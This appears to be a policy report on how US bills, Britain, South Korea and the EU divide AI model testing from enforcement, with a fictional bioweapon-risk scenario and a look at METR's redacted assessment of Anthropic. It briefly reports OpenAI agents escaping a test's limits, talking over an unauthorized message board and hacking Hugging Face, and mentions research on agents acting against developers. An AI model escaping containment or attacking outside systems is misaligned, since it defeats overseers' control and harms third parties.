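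On July 23 Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. Its five original cosponsors included Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the auditors, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. The center does not appear in the bill. In effect, the bill would separate government testing from regulation within the Commerce Department, with no stated link between the two.

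| | NIOSH and OSHA | Great American AI Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or investigates | NIOSH | The center and licensed auditors | The center, if the developer agrees | Licensed auditors |
| Who writes binding requirements | OSHA | The commerce secretary; the center's director for auditing | No one | The new under secretary |
| Who licenses auditors | OSHA, for laboratories that certify equipment | The center's director | No one | The new under secretary |
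| Who can order a suspension | A federal court, if the labor secretary asks | No emergency power | No one | The commerce secretary |
| Who brings cases | The Labor Department | The attorney general and participating states | No one | The attorney general and participating states |
| Who appoints the head | The health secretary for NIOSH; the president and Senate for OSHA | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary |
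| Funding | $366.8 million and $629.3 million in fiscal 2026 | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | No appropriation authorized; a registration fee |

The amounts for the bills are authorizations, which allow Congress to spend money but do not provide it.

The commerce secretary's power under FRONTIER would be stronger than OSHA's. If a trench is about to collapse and the employer refuses to stop work, the labor secretary has to ask a federal court for an order. The commerce secretary could suspend a model without a court order and would only have to defend the decision afterward.

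### A dangerous test result under each bill

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkmoor, plans to release a model in two weeks. Testers find that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon, because it can guide a biology graduate past problems that usually stop amateurs, using advice that is not publicly available. Larkmoor is large enough that every requirement in the bills applies to it.

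Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the center could discover this only if Larkmoor had agreed to the test. The director would tell Larkmoor and could send the result directly to the National Security Council. The director would also have the right to take part in any White House process on AI policy, which might have helped when the administration was deciding whether to ban Mythos and Fable. But nobody would have to act on the finding, and Larkmoor could release the model on schedule. The director could publish the evaluation, but would need Larkmoor's consent to reveal information the company had supplied.

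Under the Great American AI Act, Larkmoor's auditor would have a legal right to see its records, staff and systems. If the auditor had cleared Larkmoor in an earlier report and then made this discovery, it would have seven days to send the center a supplemental report. Larkmoor would then have seven days to answer, and by then the release date would have arrived.

To stop the release, someone would have to go to court and show that Larkmoor had broken the law. The draft requires an auditor to alert the attorney general when a developer's "failure to comply" with the auditing rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but Larkmoor could follow all of those rules and still build a dangerous model. The attorney general's best argument would probably come from Larkmoor's safety framework, the published plan for managing catastrophic risks that the draft would require it to follow. If Larkmoor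 had promised in that plan not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, releasing this one would break the law, but the case could stall if the plan was vague.

FRONTIER offers a more direct route. If the auditor decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. Under the bill, such risks include a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. After consulting the under secretary, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Larkmoor could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost Larkmoor $10 million a day, and people who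 did so willfully could go to prison.

Even then, the secretary would have no deadline for answering an emergency referral and no duty to explain a refusal. After a regular assessment, by contrast, Larkmoor would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to fix any problems, and the auditor would have seven days to judge the plan. The Mine Act also sets a deadline, giving the labor secretary 60 days to answer NIOSH. Congress would learn of an emergency order within three days, but the bill does not require anyone to tell it about a referral that the secretary ignored.

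If the center made the discovery instead of the auditor, FRONTIER would give it no formal way to start this process. Any member of the public could report a "critical safety incident" to the under secretary, but the term covers events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, not a worrying test result. The center's director could still contact the under secretary informally. The center might also influence the process indirectly by developing test methods. Before issuing a final order, the secretary would have to apply any relevant test methods that the secretary had published, and the center would be an obvious place to develop them.

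### Whether the center should oversee auditors

An agency that licenses auditors must be able to tell a good test from a bad one. The center already has people who can do this, and the Great American AI Act would let it hire more of them at higher pay. In 1983, the National Academies committee worried that regulators would lose the ability to understand assessments done elsewhere. The draft would avoid that risk, as well as the need to build two technical staffs when few people are qualified for either.

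The drawback is that developers might become more cautious about voluntary testing. Larkmoor might not want to lend an unreleased model to an office that could order an audit of it the following month. The draft tries to solve this by forbidding any government to use information "to regulate an activity" of the developer that gave it to the center. But the center's staff would still know what they had learned from a voluntary test, and if they ordered an extra audit soon after a troubling result, Larkmoor's lawyers could argue that they had broken the ban. The draft also leaves unclear whether the center's own test results count as information from the developer.

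The AI Security and Innovation Act contains the same ban, which might do more harm there because the bill would give the center no other source of information from inside a company. NIOSH has to pass some of its findings to the labor secretary, but under this bill regulators might be unable to use anything a developer volunteered. The ban would probably make developers more open, which is one of the main reasons to separate research from enforcement, but it would weaken the connection between research and rules more than the 1970 Act did.

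Congress could keep most of the benefit with a narrower ban that stops regulators from penalizing a developer for information it volunteered but lets them use that information to write rules for the whole industry. Pilots get similar terms under the aviation reporting program.

Combining testing and regulation would also give more power to whoever controls the center, which in 2026 was increasingly the White House. If the Great American AI Act had been in force, that control would have extended to the auditors' licenses. The draft sets no fixed term for the director and does not limit the reasons the director can be removed.

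Much of the opposition to the draft had little to do with the center. The draft would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against this, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The audit requirements would also have expired after three years. Developers would have had up to a year to hire an auditor, so the audit system might have operated for only about two years.

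### A research center with $20 million

The committee's unanimous vote suggests that a research-only center is the easiest of these designs to pass. Developers already accept voluntary testing, and the bill would cost little. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the center or drop its duties, at least for the five years before the law expired.

The $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill is double the center's 2026 appropriation but only about an eighteenth of NIOSH's budget. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. Obernolte withdrew another amendment to remove the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire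 under special rules. That limit was 15 in the version prepared for the committee.

The bill would not prevent another halt in publication like the one in June. It lets the director publish evaluations when the director thinks it appropriate, so White House officials could stop publication by persuading the director that publishing is inappropriate.

King still wants to keep the center out of regulation. He thinks it could develop test methods that both government and industry respect, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. He also wants Congress to invest heavily in the center's technical work. Congress could create this arrangement by passing both the AI Security and Innovation Act and FRONTIER, with more money for the center. The result would closely resemble NIOSH and OSHA, except that one secretary would control both bodies.

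Even then, the connection would be weaker than in workplace safety, because neither AI bill would make the new under secretary give the center's findings even the "due regard" that the 1970 Act requires of OSHA.

### An under secretary with no budget

Supporters of FRONTIER like its flexibility. The bill does not write today's technical tests into law, so auditors could change their methods as models changed. It also has fewer requirements for smaller developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had considered the June draft "net-negative as written." King quotes him calling FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced."

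The emergency power would improve on the way the administration banned Mythos and Fable. Under it, Anthropic would have received a written order explaining the reasons for the ban and the conditions for lifting it, and could have asked for a hearing. Any final order would have been public, apart from redactions. FRONTIER would make this process the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

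These protections have limits. The ban lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it. The secretary would not have to publish such an order, and until a final order was issued, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A future administration might also avoid the process by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as a foreign military's interest in the model.

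The bill's drafters have given the new office less attention. FRONTIER creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions. It does not authorize an appropriation or give the office any special power to hire technical experts. The June draft did both for the center. The only fee FRONTIER requires from developers would cover the cost of registering them. Without more money, the office would have to rely on whatever staff and funds the Commerce Department could spare.

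Within 180 days of the law's passage, the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the rules for licensing auditors and decide which changes to a model require a new report. A new office without a budget would probably miss that deadline, even though FRONTIER does not require the industry-by-industry proof that slows OSHA down. Missing it would also delay the audits, because the largest developers would not need a licensed auditor until at least a year after the under secretary had licensed one.

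The sponsors could fix this with an amendment modeled on their own June draft. They could also require the Senate to confirm the under secretary, as it does the department's other under secretaries. As written, the bill would let the commerce secretary alone choose the country's main AI regulator. Skipping confirmation would save time, but it would make it easier to appoint someone who would not challenge the secretary.

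FRONTIER could also miss some dangerous developers because only "very large" ones would need a licensed auditor. The bill defines these as companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. King points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion before it had much to sell. He would require an auditor for companies that meet either threshold.

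Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit by an outside firm to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Larkmoor could pass by following an inadequate framework.

The law would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the law might not cover it. King would allow the threshold to be raised or lowered, and would also cover any model that scored high enough on chosen tests.

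### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Great American AI Act and FRONTIER would give private auditors a legal right of access, which the center lacks. The legal battles over medical records at Westinghouse and General Motors suggest that such a right would matter. An auditor could see Larkmoor's internal records and unreleased models, and FRONTIER would fine Larkmoor up to $1 million a day if it refused.

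But the developer would choose and pay the auditor. To keep auditors honest, FRONTIER would require them to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding sources. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on their independence. An auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The June draft had no such exception, so an auditor could have lost its license over a danger it had correctly warned about.

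The threat of losing a license would be especially important because both texts let victims of a catastrophe sue auditors only for willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

King thinks competition among auditors would encourage good work, since no developer would want an auditor known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also avoid an auditor known for being strict.

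OSHA recognizes independent private laboratories that certify electrical and other equipment used at work, and manufacturers choose and pay them. These laboratories generally test products against detailed written standards, so a second laboratory can check the results. AI auditors would propose many of their own methods, which would make a lenient auditor harder to spot.

Auditors would also have to make a judgment that usually belongs to public officials. Under both bills, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor could conclude that Larkmoor's model made a biological attack more likely, but approve it because it also sped up vaccine research. The National Academies committee wanted agencies to separate the estimate of a danger from the decision about whether to accept it, but under these bills a company paid by the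 developer would make both.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to AI developers. Companies that joined would pay fees into the system. Because developers would not choose their auditors, the auditors would have less reason to please them. But joining would be optional, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. Congress could combine the proposal with FRONTIER by requiring the largest developers to accept whichever auditor the clearinghouse assigned.

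The Federation's proposal also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act independently. If so, Congress may be less able to protect an AI regulator or research director from removal than when it created the National Transportation Safety Board. That would strengthen the case for outside auditors, though the government would still have to oversee them.

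Another possibility is a regulator run by the industry under government supervision. Nguyen and colleagues describe one such plan, which Demis Hassabis published on July 14. Frontier developers would submit models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process was shown to work, developers would have to complete it before releasing a model in the United States. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

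An industry-run body could pay competitive salaries and would not depend on Congress for its budget. But it would combine testing with the power to block a release, so developers might become more guarded once testing was no longer voluntary. Its independence would also be in doubt from the start. The brokerage regulator that Hassabis took as his model has more public than industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that the public members' own conflicts of interest can shift the board's priorities over time. A body with early access to every leading American model would also be an attractive target for foreign spies.

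To limit the industry's influence, Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what counts as safe. They would also tie the companies' funding to access in multiyear agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its access after a bad result. NIOSH never needed such an agreement because it can get a court order for access, though that does not protect its budget.

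### After the November elections

Congress has not enacted any of the three proposals. The Great American AI Act is still a draft, although the other two bills contain versions of its main ideas. The AI Security and Innovation Act has cleared committee, but Saxena (2026) reported on September 17, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

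The FRONTIER Act went to both the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees. In late August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September, but it is unclear whether that session took place. He also wanted to add requirements for containing AI models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

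Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. FRONTIER has sponsors from both parties, which may help it return. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' gains in November could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. In a new version of FRONTIER, Congress could fund the under secretary's office and decide what the regulator must do when the center finds something dangerous.

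## AI testing and enforcement in Britain, South Korea and the European Union

Congress is still deciding whether one body should both test AI models and regulate the companies that make them, but three other governments already have arrangements in place. Britain has a well-funded testing institute but no regulator for the most advanced models. South Korea has a testing institute and a regulator under the same ministry. The European Union gives both jobs to one office.

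### What Britain's institute tests and publishes

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, and the technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He told Parliament that the institute worked on serious risks to security, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and did not decide what counted as bias or discrimination, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

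The institute tests models with the companies' consent. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* mentions agreements that let the institute examine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these pre-release tests with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities.

The public often learns of the institute's findings from the companies. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's description of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. The companies write these documents, so they presumably decide how much of the institute's work to include. The institute also publishes its own research briefings and gives away Inspect, model-testing software that institutes in several other countries use.

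In July 2026, the month it tested Kimi K3 with the Commerce center, the institute published a briefing on how the cost of a test affects its result. It warned that cheap tests can understate how good a model is at hacking, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, a model that fails to break into a practice network with an hour's worth of computing power might succeed with 100 hours' worth. An attacker with more money than the testers could then break into a network that the test suggested was safe from the model.

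An institute's budget therefore affects what it can find. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year (about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate) and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to government supercomputers. Transformer called this funding almost six times the Commerce center's, which it put at about $15 million. The institute's funding is almost nine times the $10 million that Congress appropriates for the center each year, which excludes the center's loan. The first ratio better describes what the center could spend in 2026.

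These figures do not include the extra £120 million that the British government promised the institute in October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement did not specify how many years the money would cover. If the government spread it over three years, the institute's budget would be more than nine times the center's $15 million, but still less than half of NIOSH's.

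The same package included £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support that laboratory with up to £200 million in free use of their models. The laboratory will not evaluate the companies' products, but a testing institute that depended on such gifts might hesitate to publish poor results for its donors' models.

### The law that Britain has not passed

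The British government once promised to give the institute a statutory basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It made the promise in its response to a 2024 report by members of Parliament, where it also agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The stated aim of giving the institute a statutory basis was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so the law might not have required them to hand over their models.

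By July 2025 ministers sounded less committed. When a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Under this approach, a medical regulator can act against a diagnostic program that misses tumors. But if the institute found that a model from Larkmoor, the fictional developer, gave serious help with a biological weapon, no regulator would have the job of delaying its release.

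In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress described NIOSH's job similarly, but the institute has no equivalent of OSHA to inform.

Pressure for a law grew after July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan what developers had to report about such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she questioned whether the chair of a public research agency could keep that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic.

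Later in September, Parliament's human rights committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). If Britain created this body and kept the institute separate, the two would closely resemble OSHA and NIOSH.

In October the Commons business committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In November the committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute was not a regulator. Under the voluntary system, companies do not have to provide models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute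 thinks a model is more dangerous than they do.

The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of any power to stop a release. It wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks were acceptable, with researchers informing that decision. In 1983, the National Academies committee recommended much the same division between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it.

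A statute could also make the institute more accountable. In a September letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away. NIOSH, by contrast, must by law report to Congress every year on the money it receives and spends.

### Whether the lack of powers gets the institute access

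If companies become secretive around agencies that can punish them, they should be more open with an institute that cannot. The institute attributes its privileged access to close collaboration with AI companies, and the business committee agreed that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's work possible.

But the Commerce center cannot punish anyone either, and Transformer found that the same OpenAI and Anthropic documents did not credit it with finding any vulnerabilities. The center may have reported some privately, but the British institute's larger budget and staff probably explain more of its success than its inability to punish. A developer that gives the institute access to a model gets free testing from skilled people with close links to the intelligence services.

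Developers may also cooperate to convince ministers that Britain does not need a law. In that case, they might give the institute less access if the threat of regulation went away.

Relying on developers' consent has failed more than once. In 2024, members of Parliament said the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the government's AI summit the previous November (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). They wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

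A more surprising failure came in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them, then withdrew the request after 17 days. This could happen even if the companies trusted the institute, because their own government had intervened. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill therefore also relies on the goodwill of any government with influence over that company.

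A British right of access might not have solved this problem. The business committee pointed out that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could still make testing a condition of selling a model there. But if such a law conflicted with a request from the White House, a developer might launch its model in Britain later than elsewhere.

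Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help set requirements for private testing firms, and to develop ways to verify safety claims and trace what AI agents do. The institute could continue this work if its relations with a developer broke down, but the government would not learn from it whether an upcoming model was dangerous.

Some critics object more broadly to the lack of binding rules. A member of the House of Lords said in June 2026 that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, had described the government's approach to AI as chronically insufficient and out of step with the public (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). Someone could share this objection and still want to keep the people who test models separate from the people who enforce the rules.

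### South Korea's institute and its ministry

South Korea has both a safety institute and binding rules. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and officials called its safety duties for frontier AI the first of their kind in any country's law.

The law covers research and enforcement in separate articles, according to the English table of contents published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Article 12 covers the AI Safety Institute. Article 32 requires developers to ensure that certain AI systems are safe, Article 40 covers investigations, and Article 43 covers fines.

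South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the AI Basic Act became law, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. The Act then gave it a legal foundation, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the Act makes the science minister responsible for setting up, designating or running an institute that researches and analyzes the risks of AI. The minister's department also investigates companies and orders them to correct violations.

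South Korea can fine companies for disobeying a corrective order, refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a representative, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Its inspectors therefore have a legal claim to information, which Britain's institute does not have. But the fines are small. PYMNTS reported a maximum of 30 million won, or about $20,400, for failing to label AI-generated content, while OSHA can propose more than $160,000 for a willful violation. If the same maximum applies to refusing an inspection, a large developer with something to hide might pay the fine rather than allow the inspection.

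The ministry has also barely started enforcing the law. It calls its approach "minimum regulation," according to the International Trade Administration, a US trade agency. It is generally postponing investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. South Korea's experience therefore cannot yet show whether developers become more guarded with a safety institute when a regulator could act on what the institute learns.

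The division of duties resembles the one in the 1970 Act, but the two bodies are much less independent of each other than NIOSH and OSHA are. One minister is responsible for both research and enforcement, though the National Academies committee saw some benefits in this kind of closeness.

The South Korean ministry has the same conflict of interest as the Commerce Department, because it promotes the industry it regulates. The Act has 17 articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and 10 on ethics and trustworthiness. An institute that found a serious danger in a leading South Korean model would be reporting it to the minister responsible for that model's commercial success.

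Article 39 could also weaken the separation between research and enforcement, because it lets the ministry delegate authority and entrust tasks to other bodies. If the ministry used it to have the safety institute carry out inspections, developers would have to treat the institute's researchers as part of the enforcement staff.

### One office for both jobs in the European Union

The EU separated scientific advice from decision-making when it created its food authority, but did not do so for AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, both evaluates general-purpose AI models and enforces the rules for their makers. National authorities oversee most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

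Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. Those with the most advanced models must notify the Commission of them, and assess and reduce risks that could affect society as a whole. But the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

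Suppose Larkmoor sells its model in Europe, and the Office suspects the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Office would probably start with a "technical compliance dialogue," in which Larkmoor's staff would explain how they tested the model and what they did about the results. The European Commission calls this dialogue its first tool of choice.

If the answers were unsatisfactory, the Office could formally demand Larkmoor's documents. It could also demand access to the model and test it, or appoint independent experts to test it. This access can include the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office could then order Larkmoor to reduce the risk or, in a serious case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

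The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). If Larkmoor had €10 billion in revenue, it could owe €300 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission imposes the fine itself, and the company can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice. The United States separates proposing a penalty from deciding it more than the EU does, because OSHA only proposes an employer's penalty and the independent Review Commission decides it.

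The main outside check on the Office's science is a panel of experts selected by the Commission. They must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the stricter duties on advanced models. The panel must state the facts and its reasons in the alert. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act does not require it to.

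The EU's design is close to what the National Academies committee preferred in 1983, when it advised agencies to keep scientists in-house and submit their work to independent review. But the EU's panel can also raise a danger that the Office has missed or would rather ignore. Unlike NIOSH, which has its own laboratories and can enter a workplace, the panel has to rely largely on public information, its members' own research and whatever the Office shares.

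By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have taken any formal action against the maker of a general-purpose model under its new powers, and the panel did not appear to have issued a public alert. In January the Commission began investigating the social network X over manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool, Grok, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

The powers may have had an effect despite four months without a fine. The Office said it would continue its dialogues with developers after August and might intensify them. A developer may well answer questions more fully when it knows the Office can demand the documents. But in describing the dialogues, the Commission did not name any company or any danger that the talks reduced, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

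It is also hard to tell whether developers are more guarded with the Office than with Britain's institute. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out how a company can meet its duties, but signing does not show that a company would volunteer a dangerous finding. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly credited the British institute with finding flaws in their models. The absence of similar credits for the Office is weak evidence of what companies tell it, because a company has an obvious reason not to publicize flaws that a regulator found.

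A fair comparison would measure how much of the same information each body received about the same model, and how soon. Nobody seems to have published one. Until someone does, the EU's experience does not show whether enforcement makes AI developers more secretive.

### How quickly test results go out of date

NIOSH's 1974 recommended limit for silica was still useful 42 years later because silica dust scars the lungs the same way it did then. But an AI test applies to a particular model, which the developer may replace within months.

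METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published the review on November 5. It assessed the models that Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that the company had set as an early warning.

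In a longer assessment published the same day, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of AI capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, the 16 weeks brought as much progress as about seven months at the earlier pace. METR's description of the July models could therefore be accurate but reveal little about the models Anthropic was using in November.

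A test result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The British institute's briefing implies that a model can do more when its user pays for more computing power. If computing gets cheaper, attackers may be able to afford attempts that seemed unrealistic when the testers set their budget.

An AI regulator may need to respond to a research body's findings faster than regulators in other fields do. The US transportation secretary has 90 days to answer a safety recommendation, which is reasonable when an airliner will stay in service for decades. An AI regulator that took 90 days to answer a finding about a new model might reply after millions of people had started using it. If it took as long as OSHA usually takes to write a rule, the model would probably have been retired long before.

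A rule that requires a testing method should last longer than one based on a single test result. For example, a regulator might require every new frontier model to pass the latest version of a biological weapons test, which a research institute would keep up to date. Similarly, NIOSH recommends methods for sampling air, as well as exposure limits, in its criteria documents.

But test methods also become outdated. Once every leading model passes a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and testers need to invent a harder one. Some research listed by METR shows that the AI capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An AI institute therefore cannot finish its main work on a danger and move on, as NIOSH might after recommending a limit. It needs steady funding and staff, and a halt of a few months could damage its work more than it would a long study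 of miners.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

AI testing also differs from workplace research because a few companies own what the researchers want to study. NIOSH can buy a chemical and test it on rats, and if one factory refuses to cooperate, it may find the same hazard at another. Researchers can download some AI models, such as GLM-5.2, and test them without anyone's consent. But only Anthropic can give them access to its unreleased models or its records of how it built its models.

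METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analyzing the data.

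METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each AI model helps a company build a better one, progress could become too fast for anyone to test each model properly. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about this estimate and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

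Estimates from the test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or Anthropic had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its competitors had.

Readers cannot see most of the other evidence that would help them choose between these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. The company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers."

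That reason deserves some weight, because if Anthropic had found a faster way to train models, publishing it could help competitors and might make AI more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic decided which ones were necessary.

NIOSH, by contrast, can overrule an employer's trade secret label and must report the concentrations it finds. Under terms like METR's, the popcorn company in Jasper could have let NIOSH say that butter flavoring was probably harming workers, but deleted the air measurements and most of the lung test results from the report. Other popcorn makers would have been warned but could not have compared their own air with the plant's.

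METR negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the case is missing. By contrast, the public does not know what the Commerce center found in its latest test of an American model.

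Redaction seems to matter more for some subjects than for others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The speed of a company's research is probably more commercially sensitive than the risk that its agents will misbehave, so the four companies had less to lose from openness in this report.

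Even with the redactions, the access revealed information that the public would not otherwise have learned. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outside tester with access only to Anthropic's public models could not have discovered the difference between the two versions.

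The conclusion also reached many more people than the evidence did. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had led many people to expect rapid progress sooner. Like NIOSH, METR can sometimes influence people without having any authority over them, but most of those people had to take METR's word for the central finding.

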